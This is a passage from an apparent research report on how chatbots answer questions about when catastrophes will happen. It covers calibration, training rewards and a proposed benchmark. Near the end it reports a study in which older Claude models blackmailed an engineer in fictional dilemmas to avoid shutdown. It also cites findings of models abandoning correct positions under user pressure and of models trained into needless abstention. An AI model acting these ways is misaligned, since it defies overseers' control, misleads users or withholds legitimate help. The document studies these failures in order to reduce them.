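3. Give the chance over a period that fits the person's decision, or explain why no sound number exists. Someone buying a house needs decades, and a tourist needs a week.

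4. Name the source and the date of the estimate, and mention what would change it. An asteroid's chance of impact can be out of date within a day, while an earthquake estimate may last for years.

5. Add one practical step if a useful one exists. If none does, leave it out. Telling people to stock up on water for human extinction would be silly, and would suggest that the chatbot had not understood the question.

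Published estimates often cover a different period from the one the user needs. If the hazard rate is roughly constant, a chatbot can convert a 30-year chance, *P*₃₀, into the chance over *T* years with

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*₃₀)^(*T*/30)

At a constant rate, the 30-year Bay Area figure of 74.1% converts to 36% over ten years, 4.4% over one year and roughly one in 1,200 for a week's visit. This conversion does not work when the danger falls on particular days, as with a possible asteroid impact, or when the rate is changing quickly, as in a military crisis.

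### Five model answers

Suppose that in early October 2026 someone asks whether the world will end on the 12th, as a pastor has prophesied. A good answer might read:

> No, there is no good reason to think so. The date comes from Joshua Mhlakela, a South African pastor whose earlier prediction, for 23 September 2025, did not come true. He bases the new date on visions and religious interpretation, not on scientific observations. You don't need to change your plans or spend your savings.

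This answer gives no probability, unlike ChatGPT's reply to Life.ru. No record could show whether 0.1% is more accurate than 0.0001%, and the advice would be the same for both. A disaster could still happen on the 12th by coincidence, as on any day, but the prophecy does not make it more likely.

For the next large San Francisco earthquake, there is a good published estimate, and the answer should use it:

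> Nobody can predict the day. In September 2026, the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Bay Area within 30 years at about 74%. That is roughly 4% in any year, or just over one in three over ten years. Larger earthquakes are less likely. A swarm of small earthquakes nearby would raise the chance for a while. If you live in an older house, it would help to check whether it is bolted to its foundation and to fasten heavy furniture to the walls.

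The yearly figure assumes a constant rate, which is close enough for this purpose.

The start of a world war is harder, because the record offers so little:

> Nobody can give you a date for another world war, and it may never happen. There is no reliable probability either, because two world wars since 1900 are too few to work out a rate, and nuclear weapons have changed the risks. Between 1823 and 2003, a new war between countries began about every two years, but very few spread across the world. If one conflict worries you, you could ask about it by name and for a set period, such as the next three months, since there may be current forecasts for that. If you live near it or plan to travel there, it's worth checking your government's advice.

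A model should give no number for the chance of another world war, because there have been too few to estimate it precisely. Two world wars in about 126 years suggest a rate of 1.6% a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.7%. Over ten years, that means a chance anywhere between 2% and 44%. Even this range assumes that the rate has stayed the same since 1900, which nobody has reason to believe. A chatbot that offered only the middle of the range would hide this uncertainty.

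Now suppose that someone writes at three in the morning that they cannot sleep, and asks when AI will kill everyone. The wording takes for granted that it will happen, so the answer has to correct that first:

> That sounds like a hard night. Nobody knows whether AI will ever kill everyone, so nobody can tell you when. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4% among experienced forecasters and 3% among specialists in AI risk. Some researchers put the risk much higher. You don't have to settle this tonight, and more searching is very unlikely to turn up an answer. It may help to put the phone in another room and do something quiet. If worry often keeps you awake, a doctor or therapist can help.

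The answer still includes the numbers and the fact that some estimates are much higher. A researcher who asked the same question could get more detail about who took part, how old the estimates are and why nobody can check them, but the figures would be the same. The answer also doesn't tell the person that there is nothing to worry about, because nobody can promise that.

The model answer leaves out a probability for tonight. If the specialists' 3% were spread evenly over every night until 2100, the chance for tonight would be about one in 900,000. But nobody has good grounds for spreading the risk evenly, so this comforting figure would be as invented as a date.

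If someone who can't sleep asks again an hour later when an AI catastrophe will happen, the model should give the same estimate, say that nothing has changed since the last answer, and turn to the sleeplessness. If the person mentions self-harm, getting help takes priority over the question about AI. If the person believes that a chatbot has revealed the date to them, the model can take the fear seriously without treating the belief as plausible.

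The last case is the follow-up "just one date, no caveats". After the earthquake answer, a chatbot could reply:

> Any single day I named would have at most about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. If you want one year to remember, I'd pick 2042, because the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Bay Area reaches 50% by about then.

This answer is short and gives only one year. It explains the year in the same sentence, so readers are less likely to lose the explanation than a warning at the end. It is still a compromise, because at a constant rate a 90% prediction interval runs from about 2028 to 2093, and someone who remembers only "2042" will have forgotten what the year means.

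A world war or extinction caused by AI may never happen, so a model has no year to give. The best reply is a single sentence, such as "There is no date to give." This respects the user's request for brevity, and the model can repeat it as often as the user insists. Claude was right to refuse in the Jerusalem Post's exercise, but it eventually gave in and named a weekend.

A user who asks for "just one date" without caveats normally still expects the date to mean something, so a model should not make one up. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, users could override the default against lying, but only with an explicit instruction, and asking a model to leave out its warnings is not an instruction to invent a date. If the user replies that any date will do because it is for a game, the model can pick one.

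### When the usual answer does not fit

Dates that astronomers can calculate need no probability. A total solar eclipse will occur on 2 August 2027, and hedging that date would make the answer worse. An answer about a possible asteroid impact needs both a firm date and a probability of impact.

A model can invent a date for the apocalypse in a novel, because the novelist doesn't expect it to be true. OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, which the model should supply for the same reason. A realistic emergency alert with a real agency's name and tomorrow's date is riskier, since other people may see it without the story around it. The model can set the alert in an invented place or make the fiction obvious in the text.

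A forecasting contest requires an answer to every question, and the answers go to a scoring program rather than a worried person. A model should therefore follow the required format and give its honest estimate, even where it would decline to name a date in conversation. If the contest asks for a date, the model needs to know how the answer will be scored, because the median date and the most likely date can be decades apart. Anyone who later shows the entry to the public should include the explanation that the contest format left out.

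In a live emergency, a chatbot should change the order of its answer and put official warnings first. If someone on a coast has just felt a long, strong earthquake and asks when the tsunami will arrive, the answer should begin with "move to high ground now." An arrival time may well exist, because tsunami warning centers calculate arrival times once they have located an earthquake. The chatbot should pass on the official time if it can retrieve the current warning, but should never estimate one itself. Its information may be several minutes old, which hardly matters for a 30-year earthquake forecast but could be fatal for someone on a beach. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy information of this kind.

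A chatbot should contradict an official warning only after the authorities have withdrawn it, even though official warnings can be wrong. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert about an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. A chatbot that doubted the alert would have been right, but it should still have told people to take shelter and follow official updates, because sheltering for 38 minutes does much less harm than ignoring a real missile.

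## Training models to give calibrated answers about timing

How a model responds to a request for an exact date depends mostly on what its training rewarded, even if its developer has a rule against inventing dates. Common training methods reward confident guesses, while newer ones reward honest probabilities but can also teach a model to avoid answering.

### Why training rewards guessing

A model first learns to imitate text, and people who write about future disasters often name a date without saying how uncertain it is. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The model generates false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate when telling true statements from false ones in an equal mix. If no pattern in the text reveals a date, the model can do no better than chance at telling whether a proposed date is correct,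 so nearly every date it generates will be wrong.

In a later stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined datasets of these comparisons and found that the raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Raters also cannot check a future date, so they may prefer a confidently invented one to an honest "nobody knows".

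Automatic grading adds to the problem because most tests give a wrong guess and "I don't know" the same zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a more flexible scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Under such grading, a model has a better chance of scoring with "September 30" than with "sometime in autumn", even when the evidence supports nothing more precise than autumn. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

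Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

In the earlier example of a 60% chance of an attack within 30 days, any single day has a 2% chance. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so naming a day scores −0.96 on average and "within the next 30 days" scores +0.20. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points and even the 30-day answer scores −0.60, so the model scores best by saying "I don't know". Training with such penalties should therefore teach a model to be only as specific as its evidence allows. But the method scores only right answers, wrong answers and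 "I don't know", so it cannot reward a model for saying "60%" instead of "80%".

### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, *q*, with each answer. The reward was

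*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score of the model's confidence.

Suppose that a date has a 2% chance of being right.

| Confidence stated | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396 | −0.02² = −0.0004 | 0.02 × 0.0396 − 0.98 × 0.0004 = 0.0004 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.40² = 0.84 | −0.60² = −0.36 | 0.02 × 0.84 − 0.98 × 0.36 = −0.336 |

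If an answer has a 2% chance of being right, a reward for correctness alone would average 0.02 whatever confidence the model stated, so training would not favor the honest figure. When the reward also scores the stated confidence, its average is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true chance *p*. That maximum is *p*², so training also favors the answer most likely to be right.

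The reward for correctness is necessary because a model scored only on its stated confidence could answer "30 February", state 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. The logarithmic score would leave a similar loophole even with the correctness reward added. A date given with an honest 2% confidence would earn about −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong date given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

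Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 questions, many of which left out information needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first stage | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
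| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. With dates, it might give a 30% chance to each of five different days.

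Telling a model to think about its uncertainty achieved much less. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a later method, DCPO, that trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately, because the goals of accuracy and calibration can conflict.

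### Learning from resolved questions

A model can be rewarded for a forecast only once the outcome is known. Developers avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's training text ends, whose outcomes they already know but the model hasn't seen.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, automatically produced forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and kept the best remaining question from each article. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any that still contained it. About 52,000 questions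 remained, 7% of those originally written.

Chandak and colleagues found that filtering their training questions made a large difference. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. But they also removed questions with numeric answers, which would exclude most dates, so the model learned to predict names and places rather than timing.

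Later news can also reveal an outcome. Ordinary search engines don't reliably exclude it because websites update old pages. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly news archives and gave the model only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. Systems that search the live web need more safeguards. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, filtered searches by date, had a language model check the results, cut off data tools at the forecast date and blocked sites that publish the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

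Leaked information about outcomes does more lasting harm in training than in a test, because the model may learn to depend on it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewards based on known outcomes may also teach a model to write explanations that fit what happened rather than what the evidence supported at the time. Readers could then find such a model's reasons for a date more convincing than they should.

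Individual outcomes are also a noisy training signal. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 20% chance will look wrong one time in five, and training will then discourage good reasoning. Bad reasoning also has a good chance of producing the right answer on yes-or-no questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise and the shortage of similar past events among the main obstacles. Both problems are worst for catastrophes.

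### Measured gains

Training on resolved questions has worked well for near-term events. In 2025, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reported that training made a fairly small model much better calibrated and at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1. Chandak and colleagues trained an even smaller model to perform nearly as well as several large ones on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

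In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model trained on about 2,100 questions scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. The small model cost about 5% as much. The difference of 0.002 on 265 test questions is too small to show which model was better. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, because calibration error fell by 30% to 40% in every version of the experiment.

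*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study most relevant to timing, trained a model to forecast the same event on several dates as news came in. It used 1,028 events from Polymarket and 3,965 combinations of event and date. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than the ones given earlier because they sum the squared errors for every possible outcome. Giving all outcomes an equal chance would score 0.771.

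Training with only one date per event lowered the score to 0.668. The advantage of several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but only 0.017 within three days of the outcome. The model trained on several dates also had almost four times as many examples, so the variety of dates may not explain the whole difference.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at using it. When given the same articles, the model scored about 0.06 better after training than before. The articles that the trained model found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, a skill a chatbot also needs when a user shows it news of troop movements.

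Even with a good reward, a training algorithm can teach a model to state the wrong probability. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has a model answer each question several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to state, because the spread depends on the outcome.

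Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and the model's answers vary slightly around 20%. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary four times as much if the event happens as if it does not, so dividing the rewards by that variation weakens the effect of events that happen on training. The formula in *AlphaBet* implies that training would push the model toward about 6%. It would push an honest estimate of 1% toward 0.01%, understating the risk a hundredfold. In practice, Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who tracked only right answers would miss the problem.

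### When a model learns to hedge everything

Penalties for overconfidence can train a model to stop looking for answers. Under the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used, a date with a 2% chance of being correct earns 0.0004 on average if the model reports 2% confidence. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model gains almost nothing by looking for a better answer.

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with an equivalent reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. After they added another full point for each right answer, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples and accuracy improved. With the added point, a date given with an honest 2% confidence would earn 0.0204 on average, and 2% would still be the best confidence to state.

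That is a good result for a forecasting contest, but a chatbot trained this way would have a reason to name a day with a 2% chance of being right. It would be better to train on questions that ask for the chance of an event by each of several deadlines. A useful answer can then earn a good reward, and the model never has to choose between an invented date and "Unknown".

Hedging can also distort a model's probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to move their estimates toward 50%, and they suspect that training on human preferences is the cause. In one example, the model o3 estimated that a 14-year-old swimming record had about a 0.13% chance of falling in a typical week. At that rate, the chance over a month would be about 0.5%, but o3 answered 3%. The Paris Olympics were about to begin, which was a good reason to go higher, but o3 also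 added something for unknown risks. If a model adds a similar allowance to its estimate for a rare catastrophe, it can make the danger look several times greater.

Training on human preferences may make models both overconfident and too cautious. For example, the same model can state a false date without expressing any doubt and assign a 60% probability to an event that deserves 85%.

### Matching words to probabilities

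A scoring rule can grade "20%" directly, but it can grade "unlikely" only after someone decides what number the word stands for. Damani and colleagues summarize several attempts to train models to express confidence. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was, using the share of questions it got right as the target. Mielke and colleagues (2022) had a separate program estimate whether an answer was right, then trained the model to word its reply to match that estimate. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) used two models, a speaker and a listener, and based the speaker's reward on how confident the speaker sounded to the listener.

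The listener method could be adapted for forecasts. The speaker would describe the chance of an event in words, the listener would turn the words into a percentage, and the Brier score of that percentage would determine the speaker's reward. The speaker would then learn to use words that give its reader the right percentage. But the listener would have to interpret words as people do, and Petridis and colleagues' results show that models don't always do this.

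Developers would also need to train models on the kinds of events people ask about, because hedges that match a model's confidence on trivia can be far off on other subjects. For very small chances, teaching the model to write a rounded number is simpler.

### Correcting forecasts after training

Developers can also improve forecasts without changing the model, most easily by asking the same question several times and averaging the probabilities. If one run gives 100% and another 0%, then whatever happens, their Brier scores average 0.50, while the combined forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues lowered the Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. Murphy also found gains from averaging up to five runs.

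When a system combines several runs on a question about timing, it should average the probabilities for each deadline, not the dates. If one run gives 1 March and another gives 31 March, the average date is 16 March, which neither run gave. Averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares, such as a tendency to choose the 17th.

A second correction, Platt scaling, moves probabilities away from 50% to undo the model's hedging. The version that Alur and colleagues used is

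*p*′ = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *p* is the model's probability, *p*′ is the corrected one and *a* sets the strength of the correction. If *a* is 1, nothing changes. Alur and colleagues took the value √3, about 1.73, from earlier research so as not to tailor it to their own test. The correction lowered the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had given.

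| Model's probability | After Platt scaling with *a* = √3 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.035% |

The last two rows show why this correction is risky for catastrophes. It changes a chance of one in 100 to about one in 2,900, and the mistake would barely affect the Brier score. In the simulated cities described earlier, rare events had an average chance of 1.5%. The correction would have changed a model's answer of 5% from more than three times the true figure to less than half of it.

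The right strength of the correction also varies. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an early test on Kimi K2.5 showed a small one. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' calibration errors differ between subjects and question types, and that overconfidence is widespread. If a model is already overconfident, pushing its estimates further from 50% makes them worse. A developer should therefore fit the correction separately for each kind of question, and leave estimates for rare disasters uncorrected unless there is enough data to check the result.

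### Training on conversations

Training on forecasting questions teaches a model to estimate a probability once, but a worried or insistent user may ask for a date many times. A developer can add example conversations to the training data in which only the user's tone changes, and others in which the facts change too.

| What the user does | What the example reply should contain |
|---|---|
| Asks for the day of the next large San Francisco earthquake, then insists three times | The same 30-year chance each time, and no day |
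| Asks again in a panic | The same chance, in fewer and kinder words |
| Points out that USGS has published a new estimate | The new figure, once the model has checked it |
| Asks for the date of the next total solar eclipse | 2 August 2027, without a hedge |
| Insists that the eclipse date is wrong | The same date |

The training examples have to include both events whose dates can be predicted and events whose dates can't. If every example ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse all dates, including those of eclipses. If the estimates in the examples never changed, the model could learn to ignore new evidence. That would be a serious fault when answering questions about an asteroid, because its estimated chance of impact can fall tenfold in a few days. There seem to be no published results from training on such conversations about catastrophes, so it is unclear how many examples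 are needed.

Training examples may work better if they explain the reasons for the behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to those responses lowered it to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the test.

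A separate study from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models followed their intended values more closely if they read explanations of those values before seeing examples. The improvement extended to situations the training had not covered.

These results suggest that developers should teach a model why an invented date misleads people, and why withholding a known risk prevents them from deciding how to respond. A model that had learned those reasons from earthquake questions might apply them to questions about a war. But both studies measured whether models behaved according to their values, not whether their forecasts were accurate. A model that understood why honesty matters would still need training on outcomes to learn whether the chance of an attack is 5% or 50%.

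### Distant and unprecedented events

Nearly all the evidence for training on outcomes comes from events that resolved within weeks or months. Chandak and colleagues examined forecasts up to 2028, but they could check only whether the answers were consistent with one another. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, reports that training reduced contradictions on six of seven checks but increased them by 46% on the seventh, which tests whether the chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Even perfect consistency would not show that forecasts are accurate, since a model that gives war a 10% chance and no war a 90% chance passes that check even if the true risk of war is 1%.

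Skill may also fail to carry over between types of question. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so they trained their final model on both. Neither type asks for a date, but Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could answer date questions with a series of percentiles, from the date by which it gives the event a 5% chance of happening to the date by which it gives it a 95% chance. Developers could reward those answers using the scoring methods for spreads of dates described earlier, but they would still have to wait decades to learn from forecasts that reach decades ahead.

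Human extinction can never provide a useful training signal, because a model would always earn the highest reward by answering 0%. For the same reason, nobody can fairly score forecasts of extinction.

Rare disasters that people survive cause a milder form of the same problem. If a training set contains 100 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and training will then favor an answer of 0%. For such risks, developers can instead train a model to report published estimates, how much they disagree, and why nobody can check them.

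## Testing answers about the timing of catastrophes

No published benchmark seems to cover requests for catastrophe dates, but researchers have already built many of the parts needed for one. The table lists seven measures for a proposed test that nobody has run yet.

| Measure | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that name an unsupported date | Benchmarks of unanswerable questions | Questions about catastrophes, mixed with questions that have exact dates |
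| Drift of the estimate under pressure | Tests with up to 25 turns of disagreement | Repeated demands for one date |
| Difference between neutral and anxious versions | A study of medical risks | The same comparison for catastrophes |
| Logical coherence | Consistency checks for forecasts | A series of deadlines for one catastrophe |
| Share of true dates inside 90% prediction intervals | Tests of intervals for quantities | Intervals for dates |
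| Agreement between words and numbers | Lists of the percentages people attach to phrases | A comparison within answers about catastrophes |
| Usefulness to readers | Experiments on uncertain forecasts | A study that includes anxious people |

### The questions

The test could start with 400 questions. For 300 of them, public evidence supports no exact date. These are split evenly among prophecies, unfolding crises, hazards that occur at a known rate, and events without precedent. The other 100 are control questions that do have an exact date, such as when the next total solar eclipse will occur. A model that refused every question would avoid giving unsupported dates but fail all the controls.

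Answerable and unanswerable test questions should be similar in style, or a model could tell them apart without understanding them. *SelfAware*, a widely used question set, has this flaw. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for separating the set's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones, where 0.5 is chance, and attributes most of this to differences in subject and vocabulary. On real questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rested on false assumptions, five models scored only 0.43 to 0.67 when asked directly whether the assumptions were sound. Testers could therefore pair "What day will Apophis pass Earth?" with "What day will the next undiscovered asteroid hit Earth?"

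Every question also needs a neutral and an anxious version. "When will the next big earthquake hit Los Angeles?" could become "I'm so scared I can't sleep. When will the next big earthquake hit Los Angeles?" Both answers should contain the same estimate.

### Invented dates and needless refusals

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest existing test of this kind. The test combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The 20 models tested, all now old, had trouble with most kinds of unanswerable question but did better on questions whose answers nobody knows, the kind most like requests for catastrophe dates. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from.

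AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what cannot be answered, so "nobody knows" scores the same as a reply that also gives the 30-year chance of an earthquake. A test about catastrophes should separately record whether the answer includes a published probability when one exists.

Testers should also report mistakes on the control questions separately. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often models refuse SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for abstaining, even less than for a right answer, can teach it to abstain every time. Their own method avoided this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only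 3.1 percentage points.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer questions it should reject. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' devices. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Such a model would probably do well on questions about eclipses but invent dates for prophesied catastrophes.

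The earlier calculation for rare events also applies to invented dates. If a model invents no dates in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If the model fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

These limits apply to the whole mix of questions. With no failures on the 75 questions about prophecies, the failure rate for prophecies alone could be as high as 3.9%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% for each of the four kinds of question would take about 300 questions of each kind, or 1,200 in total.

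Asking 30 questions ten times each would not give 300 independent trials, because a model tends to repeat itself. Repeating a question does help to show how a model handles that question, but it takes many attempts. Huang and Zhang note in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) that after 21 identical answers, the chance of a different answer next time could still be as high as 13%.

### Pressure, fear and new evidence

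Three or five rounds of pressure are too few for a test. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who held a false belief and argued for it for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model had endorsed one of 100 false beliefs by a given turn. It includes the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model's first answer did not state the correct position.

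| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Models resisted much better when the false belief was a stereotype about a group of people, with failure rates by turn 25 ranging from 20% to 62%. Demands for a date might produce different rates. But a test that stopped after five turns would have missed more than half of GPT-5.6 Terra's eventual failures.

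In SPINE, emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with concessions, and models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns that used one. Yang and colleagues, who used only three rounds, found emotional appeals slightly less effective than plain repetition. SPINE's simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation developed, so it may have made emotional appeals when the model was already close to conceding. Frightened users are likely to make emotional appeals, so a test of catastrophe dates should assign tactics at random to show whether the appeals themselves cause concessions.

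Models change some of their answers even without pressure. Huang and Zhang measured this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection but with the same request to answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems. Evaluators should therefore measure drift under pressure as the change after pressure minus the change after simply repeating the question.

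The wording of the objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. Compared with the replay without an objection, GPT-5 mini changed its moral judgments 38.1 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. Testers should therefore use both "It will be in March, won't it?" and "I think you do know the date."

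Testers should record both the ratio and the difference between a model's first and last estimates. A change from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it makes the catastrophe seem ten times as likely. Testers can compare the neutral and anxious versions in the same way, and count how often each version gets an answer without a number. If only one of the two versions gets a number in 10% of 300 pairs, the standard error of the difference between their rates of unnumbered answers is about 1.8 percentage points, so the test could detect a gap of about four points.

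The test also has to check that models respond to new facts. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, because its simulated users never offer a valid reason to change position, so every change counts as a failure. In some conversations about catastrophes, the user should supply real news, such as a revised chance of an asteroid impact, and the model should revise its answer.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, 2025) tested how language models revise their forecasts, using 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. They compared each model's change in probability with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus. The models, all small and now old, matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases, and their changes were generally too small. When asked only for the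 direction, the best model was right 49% of the time.

The method may explain part of the shortfall. The models stated their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a move from 60% to 65%, the researchers' example of a sensible revision. The models in SocietyBench, by contrast, overreacted to recent news, so a test should penalize both overreaction and underreaction.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

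Evaluators can check whether a model's forecast for 2040 contradicts its forecast for 2030, even though they can't yet check whether the 2040 forecast is accurate. The chance that a catastrophe happens by 2030 can't exceed the chance that it happens by 2040, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores models on a similar rule for amounts. For example, bitcoin cannot be more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000.

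A model's chance for a catastrophe by 2040 should be at least as high as its chance for one by 2030, but a model that ignores the dates can pass this test by answering 2% to both. A stricter test also asks for the chance that the catastrophe first happens after 2030 but by 2040. That chance plus the chance by 2030 must equal the chance by 2040. If the model answers 2% again, its answers are inconsistent, because the chance by 2040 should then be 4%.

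*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten logical rules, including general versions of both of these. It counted answers as a violation if they were at least as inconsistent as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes chances of 50% and 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, the older reasoning model o1-mini broke the first rule 27% of the time and the adding-up rule 60% of the time.

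Newer models can still contradict themselves from one conversation to the next. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, most models broke most of the consistency rules in more than half of the sets. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B on one of the 30. Tests should include related questions asked in separate conversations, because a worried person may ask about 2030 one evening and 2040 the next.

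Coherence is only weak evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably make them more accurate. They also published 3,000 checks for contradictions in forecasts on questions that resolve in or before 2028. Testers can use these checks long before anyone knows the outcomes.

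### Date ranges and wording

To test a model's 90% prediction intervals, testers need events that resolve soon. Stand-ins for catastrophes could include the next magnitude 7 earthquake anywhere in the world, the next eruption of a frequently active volcano, or the end of a current ceasefire. If an event has not happened by the end of the model's interval, testers should count the interval as a miss without waiting for the event.

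If the true coverage rate is 90%, the rate measured on 100 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. That many questions are enough to detect shortfalls of more than ten points, like those Qin and Andriushchenko found for quantities, but too few to distinguish 90% from 87%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 independent questions. A hundred questions about the same war would provide much less information than 100 independent ones, because one surprise could make many of the ranges wrong at once.

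Asking models for a higher level of confidence does not stop their intervals from being too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals on rough estimation questions contained the truth only 65% of the time on average.

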